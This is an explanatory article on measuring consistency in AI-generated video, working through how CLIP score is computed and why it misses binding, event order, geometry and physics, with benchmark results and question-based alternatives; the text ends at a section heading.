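# Measuring consistency in generated video: prompt fidelity, spatial coherence, temporal coherence and the limits of CLIP score

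## Generated video, three kinds of consistency, and CLIP score

A text-to-video model, such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, is a neural network that produces a video clip from a written prompt. In video generation, a world model produces the next frames of a scene from the frames so far and an action or camera move. In Google's Genie, for example, the user can press a key to make the character in the generated scene jump. A world model estimates P(next state | present state, action), whereas a model that only continues a video estimates P(future frames | past frames). The term "world model" also covers models that predict in an abstract space without generating images.

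People use both kinds of model to make videos to watch, and increasingly as simulators. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes roboticists using video world models to produce synthetic training data, rank control policies and plan movements. A robot arm that grows longer between two frames is a serious fault for these uses, even if the clip looks good.

A single score for a whole generated clip is convenient, but when it changes, it's hard to tell why. *CausalAlign* (2026) presents a method for making camera motion in generated video consistent, and compares it with the text-to-video model Wan2.2-14B-T2V on the same prompts. With the new method, several geometric errors fell, motion became smoother and a general quality score rose, but the match between text and picture got slightly worse. Averaging these results might show a small gain or none at all. Two clips can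 also get the same middling score for unrelated reasons. A model that ignores half of its prompt probably needs different training from one that follows the prompt but can't keep a box rigid.

### Three kinds of consistency

A February 2026 survey, *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models*, divides consistency into three kinds. Modal consistency is the ability to bring text, images and other inputs into one shared space of meaning, so that the picture and the sentence are about the same thing. Spatial consistency is the ability to represent a scene in three dimensions, so that solid objects have one shape and near objects hide far ones. Temporal consistency means following physical law and cause and effect over time, so that what happens at second five follows from the scene at second four.

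These are descriptions of what a model can do. To score a clip, one needs properties of the clip itself:

- Prompt fidelity is the degree to which a video shows what its text or action input asked for. Some papers call this modal consistency, although the survey's term is broader.
- Spatial coherence is the degree to which the frames can be views of one three-dimensional scene, with correct layout and occlusion (the hiding of one object by another).
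- Temporal coherence is the degree to which objects keep their identity and their states change continuously and in the right order.

The survey calls its three constraints "orthogonal yet synergistic", which suggests that they could vary independently, but its categories overlap. Object permanence, the principle that objects continue to exist while hidden, appears in the definition of spatial consistency and again later as an example of a causal constraint on time. The survey also places the laws of physics under temporal consistency. A separate term, physical plausibility, is useful here for the degree to which motion and interaction could happen under the laws of the depicted world. A ball can keep its identity throughout a video and still move in a way those laws rule out.

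### A red ball and a blue box

A model might return four bad clips for the prompt "a red ball rolls behind a blue box and comes out on the other side".

- Clip A shows a blue ball rolling behind a red box and coming out on the other side. The colours have changed places. This is a failure of prompt fidelity, and more exactly of binding, which means attaching the right attribute or role to the right object.
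- Clip B has the right colours and the right event, but the box changes its proportions as the camera circles it. From the front it is a cube, and from the side it is half as tall again. No rigid box could give both views, so the clip lacks spatial coherence.
- In clip C a red ball goes in behind the box and a larger, green ball comes out. The clip lacks temporal coherence.
- In clip D the ball stops dead on a level floor, with nothing touching it, and a moment later starts rolling again. It keeps its size and colour and never jumps from place to place. What it lacks is physical plausibility.

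Without the prompt, clip A is a perfectly good video, but clips B, C and D are still wrong. So prompt fidelity depends on both the video and its input, while the other properties depend only on the video. The labels still overlap a little, because clip C also breaks the prompt, which asked for the red ball to come out. The input to a world model might be a camera command such as "circle the box to the left" instead of a description of the video, and prompt fidelity would then include whether the camera went left.

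### Embeddings and how CLIP learned to match

The usual automatic measure of prompt fidelity is CLIP score, which compares a text with a video frame by comparing two embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image, a text or a video. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two arrows a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

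where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |a| is the arrow's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length cancels out.

A sentence and a picture can be compared as vectors only if a model has been trained to place them in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a model, OpenAI's CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. The team searched the internet for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per phrase, for a total of 400 million. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each projects its output into a shared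 space.

Training goes in batches of 32,768 pairs. At each step the program computes the cosine of every image in the batch with every text in it. That makes about 1.07 billion cosines, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. It then adjusts both networks so that the true pairs' cosines rise and all the others fall. For image i, with s_ij as its cosine with text j, the penalty is

loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

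This treats the batch as a multiple-choice question with 32,768 answers, and the penalty is small when the true caption's cosine is well above the others. The number τ, also learned in training, controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the penalty. A second penalty compares each text with all the images in the same way, and the total loss is the average of the two.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler network that predicted which words occurred, ignoring their order, learned to recognise object classes three times as fast, and switching that network to the matching task made it another four times as efficient. CLIP therefore learned which text as a whole goes with which image. This is easier than learning what each word contributes, and it is one reason why clip A might score well.

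### The formula, and a small sum

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the trained model into a measure. They wanted to grade machine-written captions for photographs without needing human captions to compare against. For a caption with embedding c and an image with embedding v,

CLIP score(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The constants do little more than rescale the score. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues saw no negative values, and most were between about 0 and 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, and the floor at zero hardly ever has an effect. Hessel and colleagues also found that putting "A photo depicts" in front of the caption helped slightly.

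For video the roles turn round: the text is fixed and the pictures are on trial. Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025), in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit*, write out the common extension. A video with L frames gets the plain average of its frame scores:

CLIP score(text, video) = (1/L) × [score(text, frame 1) + … + score(text, frame L)]

We can work out the sum by hand using made-up embeddings of four numbers, though real ones have 512 or more. The text embedding of the ball-and-box prompt is c = (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2. The three frames show the ball in the open, half hidden, and wholly behind the box.

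| Frame | Embedding | Length | c · v | Cosine | × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in the open | (7, 5, −5, −1) | 10 | 6 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Ball half hidden | (9, −3, −3, 1) | 10 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Ball out of sight | (−1, 9, −3, −3) | 10 | 2 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0.25 |

The video's CLIP score is (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.50. The numbers are invented, but the low third row is a reasonable guess, because a frame with no ball in it matches "a red ball" poorly. The prompt requires such a frame, so following the prompt lowers the score.

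CLIP scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers compute them differently. Hu and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100 and Hessel and colleagues multiply it by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.25 becomes 25 and 0.625 respectively. *Prompt2Effect* (2026) samples 16 frames evenly across the clip, on the reasoning that averaging over many frames lowers the score of a clip whose effect appears only briefly. *CultureScore* (2026) scores a single frame, taken two seconds into the clip. The papers also use different versions of CLIP.

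*HandiVid* (2026) goes further and combines three cosines into one score: 0.2 times the match between text and frames, 0.2 times the similarity of neighbouring frames, and 0.6 times the similarity to a reference video. A 3-point drop in the total could come from a 15-point drop in text alignment or a 5-point drop in similarity to the reference, so the metric has the same problem as an overall score, even though it is named after CLIP.

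### Checking a measure against people

A measure is only worth having if it agrees with something better, and for video that usually means people.

A human rating is a score that a viewer gives on a fixed scale. Le Thien and colleagues had two annotators grade 291 single-camera and 300 multi-camera robot videos on three criteria, and an expert settled disagreements. A mean opinion score is the average rating from several viewers. *Beyond Source Prompts* (2026) uses three mean opinion scores per video, for spatial quality, temporal quality and the match with the text, and trains a separate predictor on each.

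A vision-language judge is a model that reads text and images and rates a video or answers questions about it. It is cheaper than a panel of people and can be told what to look for. *TPD* (2026) studies prompts that call for a new event late in the clip, and uses a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how fully the event appears in the late frames. The paper also reports CLIP score, but adds the judge on the grounds that similarity can't distinguish an event that appears faintly from one that never happens.

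Rank correlation says whether a measure puts videos in the same order as people do, whatever scale each of them uses. It runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Suppose people rank four clips 1, 2, 3, 4 and a measure ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. Kendall's τ (no relation to the τ in CLIP's loss) counts pairs. Five of the six possible pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's ρ works from the squared differences in rank, which here add up to 2:

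ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.80

On photo captions that experts had graded from 1 to 4, Hessel and colleagues found a τ of 0.51 for CLIP score, against 0.45 for SPICE, a well-known measure that, unlike CLIP score, needs human captions. This is good evidence that CLIP score does the job it was built for, but the result doesn't carry over to every use. *CultureScore*, a paper on how faithfully generated videos depict different cultures, reports a ρ of −0.22 between CLIP score and human preference. With p = 0.06 and few ratings, that is only weak evidence that the two run in opposite directions, but it gives no sign that they agree.

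Pairwise accuracy is how often a measure gives the higher score to the better of two items, where "better" normally means the one most people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. In tests by Hessel and colleagues using pairs of human-written captions, CLIP score picked the correct caption 99.3% of the time when the other was wrong, but picked the one people preferred only 56.5% of the time when both were correct. Guessing also isn't always the right baseline. On 250 private photographs that had never been online, CLIP score matched the majority's choice of caption in 86% of cases, but choosing the shorter caption matched it in 72%.

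### CLIP score in 2026

Five years on, researchers still report CLIP score. In October 2026, Le Thien and colleagues listed it as "Text alignment" in their main table, beside separate scores for image quality and physics. On their multi-camera tasks, the world models DreamGen and Ctrl-World never differ by more than 0.6 points in text alignment on a 100-point scale. Yet on one two-armed task, DreamGen has a Fréchet Video Distance of 233 and Ctrl-World has one of 29. This metric measures how far a set of generated videos lies from real ones, so lower is better. A third model, DreamDojo, has no text-alignment entry, presumably because robot actions steer it and there is no sentence to compare its videos with. Any world model driven purely by actions will have the same gap.

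In *Self-correction Optimization for Interleaved Multimodal Generation*, also from October, You, Ning and colleagues (2026) use the bare cosine and a vision-language judge as two measures of "cross-modality consistency" for sequences of mixed text and images. For video, they use a judge but not the cosine.

The highest text alignment in Le Thien and colleagues' table is 35.7, for DreamGen on long single-arm tasks. The same row has the worst physics figure, with about 71% of its video segments breaking the limits that the benchmark derives from real footage, because links changed length or motion was jerky. The rows cover different robots and prompts, so this one result doesn't establish a trend. But it does show that a model can score high on text alignment even when most of its video segments break these physical limits.

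## Why CLIP score misses relations, order and structure

A high text-alignment figure beside a bad physics figure is what one would expect from the way CLIP score works. The usual argument has four premises:

1. CLIP learned by picking the true caption out of a batch, and that task seldom depends on word order or binding.
2. CLIP turns each picture into a single vector, so local and geometric detail can drop out.
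3. CLIP score averages over frames, and an average has no order.
4. Captions seldom mention physics or exact geometry, so CLIP had few chances to learn about them.

If all four premises hold, CLIP score should detect whether the right things appear in a video but miss errors of relation, order, geometry and physics. The premise about averaging has been proved mathematically. The other three are claims about trained networks, and some of them have turned out to be only partly true.

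### What the matching task rewards

Suppose a training image shows a red ball beside a blue box, and the other captions in the batch describe a wedding, a tractor and a map. CLIP can pick the correct caption just by detecting a ball, a box and the colors red and blue. It would need to match each color to its object only if the batch also contained a caption like "a blue ball beside a red box", which almost never happens in a random batch.

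A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it gives a caption and its swapped version the same embedding. In an ordinary batch, ignoring order doesn't raise the model's loss. If the batch includes the swapped caption, both captions have the same cosine with the picture, so the fraction inside the loss's logarithm can't exceed 1/2 and the loss can't fall below log 2, about 0.69. Only batches with swapped captions push the model to learn which object is red.

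*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) argued that CLIP often takes this shortcut. The paper's benchmark, ARO, tests whether a model can tell a picture's true caption from rearranged versions of it. CLIP picks the true caption in 63% of ARO's attribute tests and 63% of its relation tests, compared with 50% for guessing, according to *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025).

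A model might reject a rearranged caption such as "The grass is eating the horse" without using the picture, simply because the sentence is odd. *SugarCrepe* (2023), by Hsieh and colleagues, therefore uses false captions that are fluent and make sense. On this benchmark, Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP picks the true caption 80% of the time when the false one replaces something, 73% when it adds something, and 62% when it swaps two things. CLIP is fairly good at detecting a wrong word but much worse at detecting the right words in the wrong places.

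### Same words, different pictures

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test. Four experts put together its 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption describes a tree inside a shopping cart, and the second describes the cart inside the tree.

A model passes the text test on an example if it scores the right caption higher for both pictures. It passes the image test if it scores the right picture higher for both captions, and the group test if it passes both. Random scores pass the text test a quarter of the time, and the image test just as often. The group test requires both correct pairings to outscore both wrong ones. Random scores do this one time in six, because there are six equally likely choices for which two of the four scores are highest.

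| | Text test (%) | Image test (%) | Group test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| People, all examples | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP, all examples | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| CLIP, only relation words swapped | 22.75 | 8.58 | 5.58 |
| CLIP, objects and relations both swapped | 80.77 | 42.31 | 38.46 |
| CLIP, both pictures from one photo series | 8.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

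The image test is more like scoring generated video than the text test is. CLIP does much worse on it than on the text test, and worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the two captions get almost the same embedding. Whichever picture better matches the words they share then scores higher for both captions, and the model fails the example.

CLIP did well on the 26 examples where objects and relations both change, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Here the reordering changes which objects are in the picture, which CLIP can detect. It did worst on pictures from the same photo series, which usually share people, background and lighting. Frames from two videos generated from the same prompt are often about as similar.

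Some of this failure may have other causes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text, some of it barely grammatical. All twelve kinds of model that Thrush and colleagues tested scored below chance on the group test, including several that process the picture and the words together, so CLIP's matching task can't be the whole explanation.

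These results are for models from 2022 and earlier. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* describes a move from such encoders to models like GPT-4 that take in an image and write text, and Winoground's 2022 figures don't apply to these newer models. But CLIP score uses CLIP's fixed weights, so it doesn't improve when other models do.

### Binding that the cosine can't reach

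All of these tests compare a picture with a text, so they can't show whether CLIP failed to store the binding or stored it in a way that the comparison doesn't detect. Koishigarina and colleagues designed experiments to separate the two possibilities, and their results are the main objection to the argument so far.

They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, so they knew every object and its attributes. They first repeated the usual test, in which CLIP chooses between the true caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time on simple coloured shapes, and 50% and 51% of the time on two sets of animal pictures.

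They then tested each embedding separately with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one property from a weighted sum of a frozen embedding's values. The probes predicted an attribute of one particular object, such as the colour of the cube, for scenes with combinations that were absent from the training data. On the shapes, the probes were 96% accurate with image embeddings and 100% with text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. On the animals, they were at least 95% accurate with both.

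High probe accuracy can mislead, because a vector with hundreds of numbers may hold some of this information by accident. As a control, the team trained encoders to register which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so CLIP's 96% and 100% are 30 percentage points above the control for images and 15 for text.

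Another experiment placed a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so that neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. A linear classifier on the image embedding could detect the sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but CLIP's own comparison with captions did no better than chance.

A small example with made-up embeddings shows how two vectors can both hold the binding while their cosine misses it. Let the first two numbers stand for the objects and colours present. Suppose the image network records the binding in the third place and the text network records it in the fourth:

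- picture of a red ball and a blue box: v = (2, 2, 1, 0)
- "a red ball and a blue box": c = (2, 2, 0, 1)
- "a blue ball and a red box": c′ = (2, 2, 0, −1)

All three vectors have length 3, and v · c = v · c′ = 8, so both captions get a cosine of 8/9 = 0.89. A matrix A that moves the fourth number into the third place gives Ac = (2, 2, 1, 0) and Ac′ = (2, 2, −1, 0). The cosines become 9/9 = 1 and 7/9 = 0.78, so the true caption now scores higher.

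Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix on real embeddings, using pictures paired with true and swapped captions. They multiplied every text embedding by A and left CLIP's networks unchanged. Accuracy in choosing the true caption rose to 95% on the shapes, and to 97% and 94% on the two sets of animals.

This weakens the premise about training but doesn't refute it. CLIP did learn which object is red, but the matching task didn't require the two networks to record it in the same way, which is also the explanation Koishigarina and colleagues propose. The premise that one vector drops structure is weakened more, at least for a few objects and their colours. It still holds to some extent in crowded scenes, where image probe accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. The experiments also provide little evidence about geometry, such as whether the vector records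 the proportions of a box.

None of this fixes CLIP score itself, because it uses the plain cosine similarity. It can't be relied on to rank clip A, with its blue ball and red box, below a clip with the correct red ball and blue box.

### Detail lost from a single frame

CLIP's usual image network, a vision transformer, cuts a picture into square patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each one. An extra global token gathers information from all the patches. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *RA-ClipScore* that CLIP keeps the global token and discards the patch tokens. They cite earlier work which found that the network's middle layers hold spatial information, most of which is gone by the final layer. Tong and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP can hardly tell apart, which suggests that the loss matters in practice.

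*ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) points out that the most widely used versions of CLIP expect a centre-cropped image. The largest central square in a 16:9 frame covers 9/16 of it. If a program crops frames this way, about 44% of each frame has no effect on the score, so a ball that rolls to the far left is ignored.

Better image networks could fix these problems, but CLIP score would still miss the error in clip B, where the box changes its proportions as the camera circles. Every frame shows a normal blue box. The error is visible only when frames are compared, and CLIP score never compares them.

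### Shuffled frames get the same score

Let s(i) be the score of frame i against the text. It depends only on the frame and the text, not on the frame's position in the video. The video's score S is the average of s(1), …, s(L).

Shuffling the video means choosing a permutation π, which puts frame π(1) first, frame π(2) second, and so on, using each frame exactly once. The shuffled video's score is

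S′ = (1/L) × [s(π(1)) + s(π(2)) + … + s(π(L))]

S and S′ average the same L numbers, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so S′ = S. This completes the proof.

The three frames of the ball-and-box example average 0.50 whether they run forwards or backwards. A clip of 16 frames has 16! orderings, or about 21 trillion, and all of them get the same score. If a program scores only a sample of the frames, shuffling can change the score, but only because the program may pick different frames.

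A stronger result follows if we ignore the floor at zero. Scale the text embedding to length 1 and call it ĉ, do the same for each frame embedding, and let v̄ be the average of the scaled frame embeddings. Then

S = 2.5 × (ĉ · v̄)

The score depends on the video only through one average vector, v̄, so two videos with the same v̄ get the same score for every prompt. A clip of a ball rolling behind a box gets the same score as its reverse, both for "the ball rolls behind the box" and for "the ball comes out from behind the box". A clip that flickers between two rooms, with half of its frames from each, gets the average of the two rooms' scores.

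CLIP score averages the scores of individual frames, so shuffling the frames doesn't change it, even with a better encoder. Measures of similarity between neighbouring frames do change when a video is shuffled, but they don't use the text.

### Why a completed change can lower the score

Consider the prompt "a leaf turns from green to red". A video that follows it starts with green frames, passes through mixed ones and ends with red ones. The prompt mentions both colours, so a frame with a leaf of one colour is only a partial match, and a frame with both colours is probably a better one. Suppose a one-colour frame has a cosine of 0.24 with the prompt and a two-colour frame has 0.30. A video with 6 green, 4 mixed and 6 red frames then averages

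(12 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.30) / 16 = 0.255

A video of a blotchy red-and-green leaf that never changes averages 0.30, so it wins.

The numbers are invented, but generators do make such videos. *TC-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for prompts that describe a change, found that text-to-video models often blended elements from different moments into one static pattern. Its 150 prompts cover changes in attribute (a pink chameleon turns green), relation (a basketball passes from one hand to the other) and background (the sky goes from sunset to evening above a still city).

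People rated the videos on a five-point scale, once for how completely the change happened and once for how well the video matched the text overall. *TC-Bench* then compared several automatic measures with these ratings, using Spearman's ρ:

| Measure | Completed the change | Matched the text overall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| ViCLIP, one vector for the whole video | 0.06 | 0.05 |
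| UMTScore, a video-text matching model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| TC-Score, a vision-language judge checking statements about chosen frames | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| One human rater against another | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A correlation of −0.09 suggests that CLIP score is useless for ranking these videos, though it is too close to zero to show that the score ranks them in the opposite order to people. *TC-Bench* also reports that CLIP score is often low for videos that complete the change. Dropping the frame average isn't enough by itself. ViCLIP encodes the video as a whole, so the proof about shuffled frames doesn't apply to it, but it does little better.

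CLIP can still track a change if each frame is compared with simpler captions and the scores are kept in order rather than averaged. *TC-Bench* split each attribute prompt into its start and end states, such as "a pink chameleon" and "a green chameleon", and compared every frame with both. In a video that completes the change, similarity to the first caption should fall over time and similarity to the second should rise. Real videos showed this pattern, but the curves for text-to-video models were flat.

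### What captions and prompts leave unsaid

The premise about captions has the least direct evidence. *TC-Bench* notes that the text CLIP learned from describes static images, not transitions or motions. This is plausible because people seldom caption a photograph with a speed or an angle. Counting mentions of speeds and angles in CLIP's 400 million training captions would test the premise, but OpenAI didn't publish the captions with the model.

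For physics, though, a simpler argument works without the premise. The frames of clip D show the red ball and blue box described in the prompt, which includes nothing about momentum. Even a perfect measure of the match between frames and text would therefore not penalize a ball that stops and restarts by itself. If the prompt were "a glass falls and shatters", CLIP score could detect the broken glass, but not whether it broke before it hit the floor.

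### Different videos, nearly the same score

*EIDT-V* (Jagpal, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025) compared seven ways of making videos with image generators that had no video training. The methods' average CLIP scores, as unscaled cosine similarities, ranged only from 0.271 to 0.294, though the videos were very different. For example, structural similarity between neighbouring frames ranged from 0.43 to 0.81.

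Eight people also ranked the output of four of these systems, all built on the same image generator, from 1 (best) to 4:

| System | CLIP score | Mean rank, match with prompt | Mean rank, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2V-Zero | 0.294 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| EIDT-V | 0.278 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| DirecT2V | 0.276 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Free-Bloom | 0.271 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Free-Bloom has the lowest CLIP score, but people ranked it best at matching the prompt. CLIP score orders two of the six pairs of systems the same way people do and four the opposite way, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33. With only four systems and eight people, this is weak evidence of a reversal.

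Small differences in a measure with a narrow range can still be reliable if the measure is precise. The scores within each system have a standard deviation of 0.022 to 0.034, about as large as the whole range of averages across systems. If that is the spread over the 50 test prompts, however, the averages are much more precise, and the gap between T2V-Zero and Free-Bloom would be almost five standard errors, too large to be chance. CLIP score would then reliably reflect some difference between the two systems, though not the one people care about.

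The results for one prompt, "a chameleon changing colors on a branch", hint at what that difference might be. Jagpal and colleagues observed that T2V-Zero's frames were coherent but the chameleon didn't change colour. As in the leaf example, CLIP score would favour a static video that matches most of the words in every frame, but one prompt can't settle whether this explains T2V-Zero's lead.

### Attempted repairs

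**Training with hard negatives.** A hard negative is a false caption close enough to the true one to make the model learn the difference. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on captions in which they had shuffled nouns and adjectives, and called the result NegCLIP. This puts the swapped caption into the batch, so a bag-of-words model can no longer get its loss below log 2. The matrix A uses the same kind of captions, but it has only about 262,000 weights to train, against 151 million for NegCLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the two on the same benchmarks, after training both on captions from COCO, a large collection of photographs:

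| Model | ARO, attributes | ARO, relations | SugarCrepe, replaced | SugarCrepe, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63% | 63% | 80% | 62% |
| NegCLIP | 71% | 81% | 85% | 75% |
| CLIP with matrix A | 69% | 82% | 82% | 74% |

Both methods help a lot with relations and less with attributes, where about three choices in ten are still wrong. Results on real photographs are also well below the 94 to 97% that the matrix reached on computer-generated scenes. Adding the matrix makes CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects. Either method could lower clip A's score, but averaging frame scores would still give a shuffled video the same score as the original.

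**Scoring regions and attributes.** RA-ClipScore uses the patch tokens that CLIP normally discards, taking them from the second-to-last layer, where they still carry spatial information. For each attribute, it compares every patch with two prompts, "This is a photo of [attribute]" and "This is a photo without [attribute]", and computes how much better the patch matches the first. It then combines the patch scores into one, giving more weight to patches that resemble the attribute. Lu and colleagues paired the prompts because CLIP's training makes captions compete with one another, whereas attributes such as glasses and a beard can appear on the same face.

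They measured how well the scores separate pictures with an attribute from pictures without it. They used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. For small local attributes, d rose from 1.47 with CLIP score to 2.03, and for attributes of the whole picture, from 0.83 to 1.13. The gain in classifying face attributes was much smaller, from 79.44% to 79.75%.

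RA-ClipScore can also show where in an image a generator tends to place objects. BigGAN, an older image generator, consistently drew certain objects, such as electric guitars, at a diagonal of about 45 degrees. The method works on still images, and Lu and colleagues list composition, counting and negation among CLIP's remaining limits. Clip A would pass separate checks for "red", "blue", "ball" and "box".

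CLIP's standard text network reads at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a long video prompt can lose its ending, including the event meant to come last. To stay within the limit, Jagpal and colleagues allotted 60 tokens to the fixed part of a scene and 15 to what changes. Kreiss and colleagues note that some versions of CLIP use text networks without this limit. Using one would bring the missing words into the score, but there is no obvious reason it would improve binding. A longer limit also doesn't address a problem that Kreiss and colleagues found in their tests on image descriptions, where similarity-based measures tended to be less sensitive to grammar than measures based on the probability a language model assigns to the text.

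**Scoring against a default prompt.** When a text-to-video model fails, it often makes a good video of an easier prompt. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, call this the default prompt, and write it by removing or relaxing the difficult part of the request. "A sandcastle on a beach where a wave washes it flat" becomes "a sandcastle on a beach", and "a snowy beach with waves" becomes "a tropical beach with waves". Their measure subtracts one average cosine from another:

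D = average over frames of [cos(frame, full prompt) − cos(frame, default prompt)]

The beach and the castle raise both terms and largely cancel out, so D mostly reflects the part of the prompt that the model tends to leave out. A value near or below zero means that the video shows the default. To check this, Kang and Zwicker generated videos from default prompts, eight for each kind of difficulty, and measured how much closer the videos were to the default prompt than to the full one. The difference was 0.028 for unusual combinations such as the snowy beach, 0.005 for events that should come late in the video, and −0.004 for prompts with a negation, such as "a highway at sunset with no vehicles". The last result fits earlier findings that CLIP is insensitive to words like "no".

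D is still an average over frames, so shuffling the frames doesn't change it either. For late events, Kang and Zwicker also compute D on the late frames alone. This late-frame score depends on whether the wave arrives in the first or second half, but not on the order of events within the second half.

Even for unusual combinations, similarity didn't reflect most of the improvement when a repair worked. Kang and Zwicker took failed videos and tried three ways of steering the generator back to the prompt. A vision-language judge found that these repaired 48%, 52% and 54% of the failures. Average similarity to the common version of the scene should have dropped, but it changed by −0.003, 0.000 and +0.004. They therefore used the judge's verdicts instead of similarity to measure which repairs worked.

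## Prompt fidelity, and questions in place of similarity

Most newer measures of prompt fidelity use questions about the video instead of similarity. Writing good questions requires a list of what the prompt specifies.

Take the prompt "two red balls roll behind a blue box, and then a dog knocks the box over". It sets six kinds of requirement:

- objects: balls, a box and a dog
- counts: two balls, one box and one dog
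- attributes: the balls are red and the box is blue
- relations: the balls end up behind the box
- actions: the balls roll, and the dog knocks the box over
- order of events: the rolling comes before the knocking

If a prompt sets N requirements and a video meets m of them, the video's prompt fidelity is m/N. Anything the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the floor, is up to the model.

This definition is less exact than it looks, because some requirements are only implied. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts a question about whether the background suits "a gazelle chases after a lion", on the grounds that these animals imply something like a savanna, though a zoo might also be suitable. The fraction also doesn't change when a video includes something the prompt didn't ask for, such as a cat.

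### Faithful videos of impossible things

Prompt fidelity is how well a video matches its prompt, regardless of how realistic or attractive it is. If the prompt is "a shattered glass reassembles itself", a video of a glass shattering normally is more realistic than a faithful one, but it doesn't show what the prompt describes.

Text-to-video models tend to make this kind of mistake because they learned from videos of the real world. Tilak and colleagues tested five of them on 100 prompts that break physical, biological or social expectations or change the flow of time. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted yes/no questions about each prompt, people removed the bad ones, and two annotators answered the remaining 1,364. On average, the models got the subject right 90% of the time and the action right 59%. Prompts that changed the flow of time were the hardest, with an average score of 0.65.

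Runway Gen 4.5 ranked first overall with 0.84, ahead of Sora 2 (0.77) and Veo 3.1 (0.76), but it makes silent videos, so it was not scored on questions about sound. On subject, action and environment alone, the three models are nearly tied, with Sora 2 averaging 0.85, Runway 0.83 and Veo 3.1 0.82.

Tilak and colleagues used human annotators because vision-language judges learn from much the same data as the generators. A judge that has learned that glasses shatter may approve a video of one shattering even when the prompt asks for a different outcome. They also cite a study in which shuffling a video's frames hardly affected the performance of vision-language models. If that holds for current judges, replacing CLIP score with a judge doesn't guarantee that the order of events is checked.

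### Splitting a prompt into questions

Question-based scoring usually has four steps:

1. A language model splits the prompt into small claims and writes a question for each.
2. It links each question to the ones it depends on.
3. A vision-language model looks at the image or video and answers the questions.
4. A program averages the answers.

The early versions were for still images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had GPT-3 write two questions for each element of a prompt, such as "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". The score is the share of questions that the answering model gets right:

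faithfulness = (1/N) × [number of questions with the expected answer]

This agreed with human ratings much better than CLIP score did, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.60 against 0.33.

TIFA did not link its questions to one another, and some of them overlapped. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, pointed out that an answering model might answer "no" when asked whether a picture contains a motorcycle and then "yes" when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. Their method asks the second question only if the answer to the first is yes. Each question must also be atomic, meaning it covers a single fact. Experts who checked 30 prompts judged 96.5% of the new questions atomic, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

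The answers were the remaining weak point. The best answering model that Cho and colleagues tried agreed with people on 83% of questions about objects, but only 62% of those about attributes and 14% of those about text in the picture.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) went back to a single question. Its VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows the whole prompt. Lin and colleagues argued that splitting a prompt into several questions can destroy its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Cho and colleagues' method produced the question "is the someone happy?", which is no use when there are two people. A single question keeps the prompt intact, but you can't tell from a low score what went wrong. For video, Lin and colleagues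 averaged VQAScore over sampled frames, so the proof about shuffled frames applies to it too.

### A graph with physics in it

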